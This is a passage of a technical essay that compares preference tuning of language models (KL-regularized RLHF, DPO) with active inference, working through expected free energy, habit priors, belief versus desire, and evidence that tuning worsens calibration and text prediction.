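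Millidge and colleagues propose another score, the divergence between the full predicted future and the full desired one. This score still rewards curiosity because it keeps the information-gain term, and it becomes ordinary free energy once the observation is known. In the example, it matches expected free energy on A, B and C. But it has no penalty for ambiguity, so it gives D, with its faulty thermometer, the same score as A.

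*Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) supports the objection, noting that expected free energy does not have the general form of a variational free energy. Before either paper appeared, Da Costa and colleagues had argued that expected free energy follows from the physics of persisting systems, whose most likely courses of action are those that minimize it. In their more recent analysis, Champion and colleagues accept only part of this argument. They find a justification for the version that measures risk over hidden states, but no rigorous one so far for the version that measures risk over observations, which the warm-and-cold example uses.

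Nuijten and colleagues instead keep variational free energy as the objective and add "epistemic priors" to the agent's model, which make informative plans more probable from the start. They prove that minimizing free energy in this enlarged model minimizes the average expected free energy of the plans, plus a penalty for changing beliefs.

With accurate predictions and no epistemic priors, each plan's weight is exp(−goal cost), which is 0.58 for plan A, 0.30 for B and 0.90 for C. The epistemic prior multiplies each weight by the exponential of the entropy of the plan's outcomes, which is 1.65 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The new weights are 0.96, 0.60 and 0.90, which equal exp(−G), and A now ranks above C.

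The proof shows that expected free energy can be written as ordinary free energy, which lets researchers use standard inference algorithms. Nuijten and colleagues applied their method to a locked-door grid task that was too large for existing table-based active inference methods. But the proof does not explain why an agent should have these priors. The priors contain exactly the terms that were missing, and the agent has to calculate them from the predictions it is evaluating, so it could not hold them as beliefs before planning. A follow-up, *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026), uses the same construction, which needs a further correction for the agent to plan properly because ordinary free energy also rewards acting at random.

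## Matching preference tuning to active inference term by term

In versions of active inference that include a habit prior, the rule for choosing a plan has the same form as the tilted distribution:

Active inference: P(plan) ∝ habit prior(plan) · exp(−γ · G(plan))

Preference tuning: p(x) ∝ π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Here G is the plan's expected free energy and γ is the precision. *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (2021) describes γ as an inverse temperature, so raising γ sharpens the choice just as lowering β does. The terms line up as follows:

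| Active inference | Preference tuning |
|---|---|
| A plan | A whole text |
| Habit prior | Base model, π0 |
| Negative expected free energy, −G | Reward, r |
| Precision, γ | 1/β |

### The base model as a habit

The base model corresponds to the agent's habits, and the reward corresponds to its goal. The training formula keeps the preferences in a separate factor, outside the base model π0, so it does not directly represent tuning as adding preferred observations to the model.

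The three-answer example shows the separation. Suppose an agent can produce any of the answers with certainty, and its preference for each answer is proportional to exp(r). The expected free energy of an answer is then the negative log of its preferred probability, which gives 2.41 for A, 1.41 for B and 0.41 for C. With γ = 1, multiplying the habit prior by exp(−G) and rescaling gives the tilted distribution at β = 1:

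| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit prior (base model) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Preference distribution | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Choice probabilities | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

An agent with no habits would choose C two-thirds of the time. The habit prior halves that figure.

The KL penalty also has a counterpart in active inference. Millidge and colleagues consider an agent that chooses each action based on its current state instead of committing to a fixed sequence. The agent's objective includes the KL divergence of its policy from a prior over actions. If the base model is that prior, this term is the penalty used in preference tuning.

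The habit prior is optional in the theory, however. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) leaves it out of the main account for simplicity. Torresan and colleagues describe a common formulation in which the prior over plans comes from expected free energy, which leaves no separate term for the base model. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) gives a fuller rule, with a prior over plans, expected free energy and a third term for how well each plan explains past observations. The closest thing to this third term in a language model is the effect of the prompt, which π0 already includes. The word "habit" also fits a base model only loosely, because the model's probabilities come mostly from what people wrote rather than from its own past behaviour.

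Korbak and colleagues mention active inference as a wider framework that treats an agent as a generative model, but they do not match its terms to those of tuning. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, describe tuning as minimizing free energy, but their free energy is closer to the one in physics. It is the average energy, with negative reward as the energy, plus β times the KL divergence from the base model. This is the usual tuning objective with its sign reversed. It contains no preferred observations and no information gain, so the shared name does not establish a link with active inference.

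### The tuned model as one biased model

After training, the reward model is no longer needed. The tuned network gives one probability for each possible next token, with no separate factors for habit and reward. This suggests a second match, in which the finished model is a single generative model of text, biased towards what people wanted, and preferred text is the text to which it assigns high probability.

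Jan Kulveit, who studies AI alignment, came close to this view in Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024). He said that active inference often relies on "fixed priors", beliefs that evidence does not change, such as the expectation of a normal body temperature. He said that a model that has only been pretrained has no real equivalent, but that later training tries "to fix some beliefs of the model" about what a helpful assistant would say. Those beliefs then lead to predictions of particular words.

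Filan objected that people can undo the safety tuning of very large models for less than $100, which would be surprising if tuning had fixed something fundamental. Kulveit agreed that tuning probably has a much shallower effect on models than fixed priors have on humans. A person builds a model of the world around fixed priors from the start, whereas developers train a predictor first and then try to patch it.

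Active inference and tuning also introduce the bias differently. Active inference usually replaces the model's own probability for the next observation with a preference distribution, as in *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), whereas tuning multiplies the two. If we read the tuned model as a statement of preference, it therefore "prefers" text partly because such text was common before tuning. In the three-answer example, it gives B the highest probability, although C has the highest reward.

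### When the two matches agree

The two matches group the terms of the same equation differently. In the first, each text is a plan. In the second, the plan is the whole tuned model q, the observations are the texts it generates, and the preference is the tilted distribution p. The risk is then KL(q ‖ p), and the ambiguity is zero because the model reads its own tokens without error. Since J(q) = β · [log Z − KL(q ‖ p)], maximizing the tuning objective minimizes this expected free energy.

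The first match describes the training objective, in which the base model, the reward and β are separate. The second describes the trained model, in which they have merged. The two agree if training reaches its optimum, the model writes the whole text itself, and the text is sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities.

If developers train without a KL penalty, the objective has no habit prior and the first match fails. The second match still applies, because every finished model is some distribution over text. But applying to every model makes the match less informative, since it is open to the same triviality objection as the Bayesian reading.

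The matches also diverge when part of the text comes from outside the model. Suppose a model can answer from memory for a reward of 1, or search first. Searching finds a useful page half the time, which earns a reward of 2, and otherwise earns 0. The base model chooses each option half the time. Both options earn 1 on average, so at β = 1 the best policy under the tuning objective still searches half the time.

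Reweighting whole transcripts, search results included, gives a different distribution, in which the model searches 61% of the time and 88% of its searches succeed. Training the model cannot produce this distribution, because the model does not control the search engine. Rosas and colleagues use one parameter for reweighting an agent's actions and another for reweighting the world's responses, and KL-regularized reinforcement learning sets the second to zero. The habit-prior match therefore still holds if each action's weight depends on the average value of what follows, but the trained model and its tools together no longer follow the base distribution multiplied by exp(r/β).

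### Where the terms do not line up

Active inference distinguishes actions from observations, but a language model's token is an action when the model writes it and an observation when the model reads it back. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, call each token written in a conversation a "micro-action" and point out that it then joins the model's input, where nothing distinguishes it from text that came from elsewhere. They compare this to delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people cannot tell their own actions from outside influences. For example, if a model invents an expert's name in its first sentence, the name becomes part of the context for the second, much as if the user had supplied it.

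Tools make the distinction clearer, because a search engine or a calculator returns text that the model did not write, and the surrounding program can label it as a result. The KL penalty applies only to the model's own tokens, since the probabilities of the tool's responses are the same whichever model makes the call and cancel in the log ratio. The separation is still incomplete, because the labels are also text and the model can write text that looks like a tool result.

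The second mismatch is that preferences in active inference usually apply to observations that come back from the world, while the reward in preference tuning scores a whole piece of writing. Korbak and colleagues note that their account has no notion of a state. Millidge and colleagues regard the difference between rewarding actions and rewarding observations as minor, since one can rewrite either in terms of the other. For a chatbot, this means treating its finished answer as the observation. But then the model produces its preferred observation directly, like an agent that changes the thermometer's reading instead of heating the room. A reader's approval would be a more natural observation, but in ordinary preference tuning the score changes the weights and never appears in the text that the model reads.

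When a model uses tools, its observations and rewards can coincide. If a coding model runs a set of tests and is rewarded when they pass, the message "all tests passed" is both an observation and the outcome being rewarded. The match is weaker if developers score the code with hidden tests, because the model then sees the results of one set of tests and is rewarded for the results of another.

The third mismatch is that the tuning objective has no information-gain term. The KL penalty does contain the entropy of the model's output:

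−KL(q ‖ π0) = H(q) + E_q[log π0(x)]

The entropy term in KL-regularized tuning rewards variety in what the model writes, whereas information gain rewards learning about something the agent does not control. The lack of an information gain term matters little for a model that answers in one go, since it receives nothing new from the world before it finishes.

Information gain matters more once the model can search. Suppose a fact has two equally likely values and a search would reveal the true one. The information gain is log 2, or 0.69, whether or not the answer depends on the fact. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the search raises the expected reward by 0.5 if the model would otherwise have to guess the value, and by nothing if the fact is irrelevant. Reward alone can therefore teach a model to search, without rewarding searches for irrelevant facts. But the model learns to search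 only if searching led to higher rewards during training. For example, the search model trained by Chang and colleagues learned to guess without searching when correct formatting earned a bonus.

*Before Agents Decide* (2026) argues that developers rarely treat gathering evidence as a separate ability. In its example, an agent can see only one face of a puzzle cube at a time. The agent may reason correctly about that face while its next move depends on stickers it cannot see. The paper proposes that agents check whether they have enough evidence before they act, which would have some of the effect of an information-gain term without changing the reward.

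Tools also change what the habit prior makes likely. A base model might give an obscure date a probability of one in a thousand, but a much higher probability after reading a page that states it, even though its weights haven't changed. Li and Liu accordingly distinguish tuning that reweights behaviour already within a model's practical reach from methods that extend this reach, possibly through search, interaction, tool use or new information.

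### Systems with explicit preference distributions

Some recent systems deliberately use ideas from active inference. In *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) train models on problems without using the correct answers. They sample eight solutions to each problem and combine a reward for agreeing with the majority with a reward for giving a rarer answer. The rarity reward counts for more when the samples disagree. If five solutions give one answer and three give another, the larger group earns 0.46 and the smaller group 0.72, assuming the method does not sharpen the frequencies first.

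This raised a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model's average score on six tests from 33.2% to 38.5%, compared with 38.1% for a method based on majority agreement. Huang and colleagues keep a KL penalty with β = 0.001, so the match with the habit prior still applies. But their exploration reward favours unusual answers rather than evidence about the problem. The model's own votes also determine the preferred answer, so a confident majority can still reinforce a mistake.

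Luo and colleagues follow active inference more closely in PUMA, a system for counselling conversations. PUMA keeps an estimate of the client's hidden state, such as how ready the person is to change a habit. For each possible conversational move, it predicts the client's next reply and computes

G(move) = expected remaining uncertainty about the client − E[log p_pref(reply)]

Here p_pref is an explicit preference distribution over replies. PUMA chooses the move with the lowest score, and a language model then writes the response. The preferences are about what another person will say, so they apply to real observations. They are also separate from the language model, which Luo and colleagues prompt to perform each step without tuning it for those steps.

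The uncertainty term is a simplified form of information gain. Luo and colleagues drop the uncertainty before the reply, arguing that it varies little between moves. If it does vary, the score can favour a move that makes the client's state predictable even though the reply reveals nothing about it.

In tests with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, 75.9% of simulated clients reached the stage of preparing to change, compared with 52.0% for the best rival system. When Luo and colleagues removed the expected free energy score, the figure fell to 62.1%. Removing either the estimate of the client's state or the predictions of how that state would change instead lowered it to the same level, so these tests do not show that the preference distribution was the main cause. The simulated clients were language models built to become more willing to change when the counsellor mentioned reasons listed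 in their profiles.

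## Whether one distribution can hold both beliefs and preferences

PUMA represents preferences in a separate distribution, whereas a tuned language model combines what raters liked and what people tend to write in one distribution. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on preferred and rejected answers, shows what is needed to separate the two.

### A reward made of two models

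Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the formula for the tilted distribution and solved it for the reward:

r(x) = β · log(p(x)/π0(x)) + β · log Z

Here x is an answer to a particular prompt, and each prompt has its own Z. Computing Z would require a sum over every possible answer. But raters compare answers to the same prompt, and the formula for their choices contains only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels:

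P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · log(p(B)/π0(B)) − β · log(p(A)/π0(A))))

This equation predicts raters' choices from two language models, with no separate reward. DPO puts the model in training, q, in place of p and adjusts its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one, the loss for one comparison is

log(1 + exp(r̂(l) − r̂(w))), where r̂(x) = β · log(q(x)/π0(x))

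The quantity r̂ is the implicit reward. The loss has no KL term, but the penalty enters through the reference model π0, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. In the three-answer example with β = 1, the optimum has implicit rewards of −0.77 for A, 0.23 for B and 1.23 for C. These are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, each lowered by log Z = 0.77, so the differences between them are unchanged.

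Training usually starts with q equal to the base model, so every implicit reward is zero and the formula gives every choice a probability of 50%. Each update pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, and pushes harder when the model ranks the pair wrongly. If the two implicit rewards differ by 2 points, the update's weight is 0.88 for a wrong ranking and 0.12 for a correct one. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this weighting. DPO, which includes it, did at least as well as PPO-based RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarizing and holding a dialogue, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

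The loss depends only on the gap in implicit reward between the two answers, so a model can learn the preference while becoming less likely to write the preferred answer. If the preferred answer's probability falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and the rejected answer's falls from 0.1 to 0.02, the gap grows from 0 to 1.20 at β = 1.

Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so their choices depend only on differences in reward and leave one constant per prompt undetermined. For example, the comparisons can't show whether raters would prefer a good answer about tomatoes to a good answer about taxes. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward can be written as β log(q/π0) plus a constant for each prompt, so DPO loses no information that the comparisons could have provided.

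The reward depends on the ratio of two models' probabilities, and the tuned model supplies only one of them, so the paper's subtitle is not strictly accurate in calling a language model "secretly a reward model".

### What a 50:50 split leaves open

Rafailov and colleagues motivate preference tuning with a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want a model to know about the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers. Suppose that a tuned model does split 50:50 between the misconception and the correct answer. Many combinations of base model and reward lead to this result, of which the table gives four for β = 1:

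| Base model's odds, misconception to correct answer | Reward of the correct answer minus reward of the misconception |
|---|---|
| 9:1 | 2.20 |
| 3:1 | 1.10 |
| 1:1 | 0 |
| 1:9 | −2.20 |

The tuned model can give even odds between a misconception and its correction in three different cases. If the base odds are 9:1 for the misconception, people usually write the misconception, and the raters strongly favoured the correction. If the base odds are even, people write both equally often, and the raters were indifferent. If the base odds are 1:9, people usually write the correction, and the raters strongly favoured the misconception. The tuned log odds are the sum of the base log odds and the reward gap divided by β, so a user who sees only the tuned model's answers can estimate the sum but not the two terms separately.

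Under active inference, the 50:50 distribution would itself be the preference, so the model would be indifferent in all four cases. The reward implies indifference in only one of them.

Access to the base model helps, but the reward gap also depends on β and on which model is used as the reference. For base odds of 9:1, the gap is β ln 9. At β = 1 this is 2.20, and the raters would choose the correction 90% of the time. At β = 0.1 it is 0.22, and they would choose it 55% of the time. Now suppose the odds were 9:1 after pretraining, 3:1 after supervised fine-tuning and 1:1 after preference tuning. At β = 1, a comparison with the pretrained model gives a gap of 2.20, but the raters account for only 1.10 of it, and the demonstrations account for the rest. These calculations assume that training reached its optimum for a fixed reward. Without that assumption, the triviality objection applies,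 because for any result there is some reward that fits it.

Korbak's thesis describes a training method that could separate beliefs from preferences in one network. Developers score the pretraining text and train the model to imitate text given its score, for instance by putting a label before each passage. The network then has one set of probabilities for text labelled good and another for text labelled bad. Suppose that after the "good" label it gives the correct answer and the misconception 50% each, and after the "bad" label it gives them 10% and 90%. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passage is good are nine times higher if it contains the correct answer than if it contains the misconception. Comparing the probabilities after the two labels therefore resolves the ambiguity of the 50:50 split. Korbak reports that models trained this way were better aligned and more resistant to attack than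 those trained with the other methods he tried.

### Exchanging probability and utility

The same ambiguity exists in decision theory. An expected utility is a sum of probabilities times utilities, and a product does not record which factor was the belief. Rosas and colleagues call this freedom object duality. The gamble that kept its rank when good outcomes became more probable and less valuable is one case of it, a Jeffrey–Bolker rotation. More generally, for two numbers a and b, one can replace each probability p and utility u with

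p′ ∝ (a + b · u) · p and u′ = u / (a + b · u)

An option's expected utility then changes from E to E/(a + b · E). If a is positive, the new value increases with E, so the ranking of options stays the same. Jeffrey–Bolker rotations are the case a = 1.

The exchange works only if the agent ranks options by expected utility, a is positive, and a + b · u is positive for every outcome. With a = b = 1, an outcome with a utility of −2 would get a negative probability. If utilities have no upper or lower limit, b must be zero, so the probabilities do not change.

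The rotation also allows less freedom than the 50:50 case. Two outcomes with the same utility keep their relative probability under any rotation, whereas a 50:50 split doesn't limit the base model's odds. Decision theorists also have much stronger evidence than one model's odds between two answers. They start from an agent's preferences among a great many prospects, and *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) notes that these preferences fix the agent's value function up to a transformation of this kind.

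Rosas and colleagues describe two further exchanges. One swaps the probabilities and utilities, which works if the utilities are non-negative and have a finite, positive sum. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and utilities of 1, 2 and 5, for an expected utility of 2.1. Dividing the utilities by their sum, 8, gives new "probabilities" of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625. Multiplying the old probabilities by 8 gives new "utilities" of 4, 2.4 and 1.6, and the expected utility is still 2.1. In this description, the agent's actions change how good the outcomes are but not how likely they are. This is odd, but the description predicts the same choices.

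The other exchange, which underlies active inference, turns utilities into a preference distribution but still averages over a separate forecast. All these exchanges start and end with two sets of numbers, so an agent with only one set would be a different kind of system.

### Direction of fit

In her book *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words, but if either list differs from what is in the basket, the shopper should correct his by changing the basket, while the detective should change the list itself.

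Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief should change to match the world, while a desire motivates an agent to change the world to match it. A probability of 0.9 for "warm" has no direction of fit by itself. Whether it acts as a belief or a desire depends on whether the agent lowers the probability or heats the room when the room turns out to be cold.

Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume add that beliefs and desires are separate states, and that rationality does not tie particular desires to particular beliefs. David Lewis defended this view in 1988 and 1996 against the proposal that desiring something is just believing it to be good. Hájek and Pettit reconstruct his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

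1. A rational agent has a degree of belief C(A) in each proposition A and a degree of desire V(A) for it.
2. V(A) is the average value of the ways in which A could come true, weighted by their probabilities given A. Learning that A is true therefore leaves V(A) unchanged.
3. According to the desire-as-belief thesis, V(A) always equals C(A is good).
4. The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule or a standard extension of it.
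5. After the agent learns A, its belief that A is good becomes C(A is good | A). Since V(A) has not changed, this must equal the old C(A is good).
6. Ordinary evidence can break that equality, so the thesis is false.

For example, suppose someone is 50% likely to take a job and 50% confident that taking it would be good, whether or not they take it. A friend then says that people who turn down such jobs usually turn down good ones. The person's confidence that the job is good, given that they decline it, rises to 80%, which raises their overall confidence to 65%. But V(taking the job) depends only on the cases in which they take it, so it stays at 0.5, and the desire no longer matches the belief. Requiring only an approximate match doesn't help, since the gap can be large.

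Hájek and Pettit accept the proof but point out that it assumes "A is good" is the same proposition before and after the evidence arrives. If "good" means something like "good by my present standards", the proposition can change with the agent's state of mind, and the equality can still hold. Lewis had foreseen this move and thought it too easy to count as a victory. Hájek and Pettit reply that several serious ethical theories do treat "good" this way.

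Lewis argued against identifying the desire for A with the belief that A is good. Active inference goes further and represents the desire for A by the probability of A itself. His theorem does not apply directly, because the log of a probability does not average over cases as V does, but there is a simpler problem. If an agent used one distribution as both forecast and preference, and updated it on evidence, then finding its room cold every day would lead it to want a cold room.

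### The dispute over predictive processing

Predictive processing is a family of theories, including active inference, in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the errors. Critics ask why such a brain would not seek out a dark, silent room, where its predictions would never fail. In *What do predictive coders want?*, Colin Klein (2018) argued that the known solutions to this problem either conflict with the evidence or require impossible amounts of computation.

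In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) answer that some predictions are optimistic and resist correction. An animal in a famine still predicts adequate blood sugar. Because the prediction doesn't change, the error persists until the animal finds food. On this view there is "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". Predictions vary in precision, the confidence that the brain gives them relative to incoming evidence. A hunger striker temporarily gives more precision to a political expectation than to bodily ones. A child who expects to be brilliant at mathematics may work to make that true, or may revise the expectation after enough bad marks, in which case a goal-like expectation has become more like a belief.

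A good argument for the defence is that if a desire is whatever makes an agent change the world instead of its mind, then a prediction that resists evidence and drives action is a desire, regardless of its mathematical form. In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) also find it compelling to start from the idea that the brain gives some predictions priority over others.

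Such a prediction, however, stops working as a belief. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, point out that precision is zero-sum, so more weight on a prediction means less on the evidence against it. Suppose someone predicts a body temperature of 37°C and senses 35°C. With 90% of the weight on the prediction, the estimate is 36.8°C, and the person barely registers the drop that needs correcting. With 90% on the evidence, the estimate is an accurate 35.2°C, but the prediction changes to fit the evidence instead of driving action. Similarly, one state cannot represent both that a hand is at someone's side and that they want it on a mug. Some versions of the theory therefore suppose that the brain gives less weight to sensory evidence about a movement until the movement is complete. Yon and colleagues object that people track their own movements as they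 make them, and can adjust a reach if it is disturbed halfway. They also cite people with addictions who expect no pleasure from a drug but still feel compelled to take it.

Klein later added a problem about learning, described in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024). To make someone drink, the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" has to persist through long periods of thirst without water. But it should change at once when the person learns that the water is contaminated. A purely predictive agent would need an enormous list of exceptions in advance, whereas an agent with separate desires can keep its other beliefs and stop wanting the water.

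Junker and colleagues argue that the two sides are partly discussing different theories. These objections apply to the older theory, which has only stubborn, optimistic predictions. The newer theory, which uses expected free energy, separates the agent's forecast from its preferences. An agent that prefers to see red can explore, find only blue, learn to expect blue and still prefer red. Its preferences guide its choices and do not change with its beliefs, so they function as desires even though they are encoded as a probability distribution.

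Keeping preferences in a separate table from beliefs achieves little if the same evidence updates both in the same way. Junker and colleagues discuss simulations by Sajid and colleagues in which agents learned their preferences by Bayesian updating on whatever they observed most. Where obstacles were more common than the goal, the agents came to seek out obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare this to a visitor to Italy who orders spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes, concludes that it must be their favourite, and eats only that from then on.

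Predictive processing supports the claim that a probability distribution can function as a desire, but it gives much less support to the claim that the same distribution can be an accurate belief about the same thing at the same time.

### A tuned model in use

A deployed language model's weights are normally frozen, so nothing a user types can change them. This doesn't make a prediction a desire, because it applies to everything the model has learned, including that "Paris" follows "The capital of France is". Resistance to evidence turns a prediction into a desire, so a more relevant test is whether the prediction changes in response to evidence in the prompt. If the prompt states that a shop closes at six today, the model's prediction of the closing time should change to six.

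Helpfulness might behave differently. Suppose the assistant in a transcript has already given three rude and useless answers. A forecaster of ordinary text should expect a fourth. If the tuned model writes a helpful answer instead, its expectation of helpfulness has persisted despite the evidence and made the text match it, which is what defenders of predictive processing require of a desire. If the model continues in the same rude tone, the expectation was closer to a belief about the transcript. A helpful fourth answer would still need to be compared with the base model's, because in some kinds of text an apology is the most likely thing to follow rudeness. Comparing how many rude answers it takes to change each model's behaviour would roughly measure what tuning added.

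How the surrounding program uses the model's probabilities also matters. A language model can give probabilities for the user's next word as well as the assistant's, but the program samples only the assistant's words. If a word in the assistant's reply has a probability of 0.9, the program produces it nine times out of ten. The same probability for a word in the user's next message doesn't cause the user to write it, and the user may prove the prediction wrong. As with Anscombe's lists, the two have the same format but different uses. Sampling also resolves a puzzle that Junker and colleagues raise about how purely predictive agents could choose between two equally attractive options. At 50:50, the program draws one at random, and the two probabilities stay equal.

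Sampling alone is weak evidence that a model has desires, since it works the same way for a base model and a loaded die. The word a model samples is also the word that appears in the text, so a model that only writes text has few chances to detect and correct a mismatch. A coding model gets such a chance when it reads "test failed" and tries again.

Klein's problem about learning is easier for language models than for brains, because learning and acting happen at different times. The tuned model's preferences stay fixed while people use it, and developers can revise them later with new comparisons, without anticipating every exception. DPO training uses two distributions, a frozen base model and a model in training, so the preferences can change while the original forecasts stay intact. After deployment, only the tuned model remains. Its weights encode facts and preferences together, so training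 that targets one can disturb the other, and preference tuning can make a model's probabilities less accurate. By the standard of Junker and colleagues, beliefs and desires are more clearly separate in the pair of models than in the tuned model alone.

Even so, one distribution over text covers many prompts, so it can express more than a single number can. The tuned model can give a high probability to "about half" when someone asks how many people believe the misconception, and a low probability to the misconception when someone asks whether it is true. Rafailov and colleagues wanted this combination, which resembles an agent that expects blue and prefers red. The conflict returns only when one answer to one prompt has to serve as both a forecast and a choice. Asking the tuned model what people usually write would therefore give some evidence about the base odds behind a 50:50 split. This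 evidence would not be conclusive, because raters may have rewarded answers to that question too. If they liked hearing that the public is well informed, training would have shifted the model's report in that direction.

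## What preference tuning does to a model's predictions

Asking a tuned model what people usually write is useful only if tuning has left its forecasts mostly intact. The formula for the tilted distribution gives reason to doubt that it has, and shows where to expect errors.

### What the tilt implies

Truth affects the tilt only through the reward. A statement with a higher reward than an alternative should therefore become more likely relative to it, whether or not the statement is true. Two outputs with equal rewards should keep the same odds relative to each other.

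Even a reward for correct answers distorts a model's probabilities. Suppose a base model faces a thousand trivia questions with two possible answers each. It gives its first choice a probability of 70% every time, and that choice is right on 700 questions. The model is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. Developers then reward correct answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0. Unless the network memorizes the answers, it can't tell which 300 it gets wrong, so its first choice earns 0.7 on average and the other answer 0.3. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55, and gives the first choice 99.2%, though that choice is still right only 70% of the time. Always picking the likelier answer earns the highest average reward, so training pushes that answer's probability above the calibrated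 70%.

Tuning should also make ordinary text harder to predict. If the base model matched the frequencies of that text exactly, the tuned model's average loss on it would be higher by KL(base ‖ tuned). For the tilted distribution, this increase equals log Z minus 1/β times the base model's average reward. In the three-answer example with β = 1, the increase is 0.77 − 0.50 = 0.27.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) why base models should be calibrated. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, making its top answer less probable would lower its prediction loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers the loss, and they assume that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. The adjustments in the proof are exponential tilts. Preference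 tuning applies the same operation to raise reward, whereas pretraining keeps only the tilts that improve prediction.

### Calibration before and after tuning

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is the best-known early evidence that tuning makes a model's calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it as showing that this happens even when accuracy improves.

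Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison on six newer open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They used multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and read each model's probabilities for the four options. Their main measure, expected calibration error, sorts these probabilities into ten bands and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The averages over the six models are:

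| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 6.2 points |
| Tuned model, plain prompt | 71.8% | 19.3 points |
| Tuned model, chat format | 72.9% | 22.0 points |

The damage varied widely between models. In chat format, the largest Llama model's error rose from 5.7 to 10.9 points, and the smallest Gemma model's rose from 6.2 to 42.1.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. They did this with all four options, so who gave an answer had no bearing on whether it was right. Average confidence was still 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, depending on how they asked. Perhaps tuning teaches a model to expect good answers from the assistant, whatever the assistant has said. But a base model could have learned some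 of this bias from ordinary text, where people also stand by their own answers.

These comparisons combine supervised fine-tuning with preference tuning, and only preference tuning has a tilted distribution as its target. Nakkiran and colleagues measured the two separately in one family of models. They sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. The base Mistral 7B and a supervised fine-tuned version were fairly well calibrated, while a version further tuned with DPO was clearly overconfident. The theory predicts this, because supervised fine-tuning keeps the prediction loss and DPO does not.

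Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, measured calibration in OLMo 2, whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. On trivia questions, the calibration error was 16.3 points after supervised fine-tuning, 19.6 after DPO and 21.2 after reinforcement learning with checked answers. When the base model scored the final model's answers, the error was 2.7 points. Most of the error therefore seems to arise before preference tuning. Tan and colleagues measured confidence by the average probability of an answer's tokens. This average also depends on the answer's wording, which may explain part of the difference from the Mistral result.

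A model can also be poorly calibrated without having preferences. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated when they answered directly but underconfident when they first reasoned through mathematics problems. After reasoning, their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy.

The prediction about equal rewards fits the evidence less well. With a yes-or-no reward, no correct solution should become less probable. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning with checked answers, the base model's solutions became less probable whether they were right or wrong. The tilt alone cannot produce this drop in correct solutions, which fits the mode collapse seen in other experiments.

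### Predicting text and people

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, tested whether tuned models still predict text well. They measured how accurately Llama 2, OLMo and RLHF-tuned versions of both predicted nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, new scientific papers, news and chat data. The tuned versions were less accurate on all nine. The chat result is the most surprising, since chat data resembles what the models had been tuned to handle.

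A model can lose accuracy just by becoming too confident, even if it still ranks the possible next words correctly. Li and colleagues found that the ranking had become worse too. They had models guess the last word of a story passage and counted the wrong guesses before the right one. The average rose from 7.6 to 10.0 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

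The tuned models were very good at predicting their own text, giving the most probable next token an average probability of almost 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. On text by people, they were slightly less certain than the base models. Across 100 answers to the same prompt, the same long phrases recurred in the same order, like the headings of an outline. Li and colleagues argue that this may be unavoidable in a model that acts, because it can plan a long answer only if it can predict what it will write later. A model of other people's text, they argue, has to preserve the unpredictability of that text. This plausibly explains the repeated phrases, but a large enough network could in principle both plan its own answers and model other people's text, depending on the prompt.

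*Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) later found the same effect by measuring how well language models compress text, which depends directly on how well they predict it. Tuning made compression worse, and more so in recent models. The paper's figures for Seed-OSS, an open model with 36 billion parameters, imply that the base version needs 2.61 bits per token and the tuned version about 3.20, so the tuned model typically gives the actual next token about a third less probability. Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline to more advanced reinforcement learning, but the tuned version also went through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

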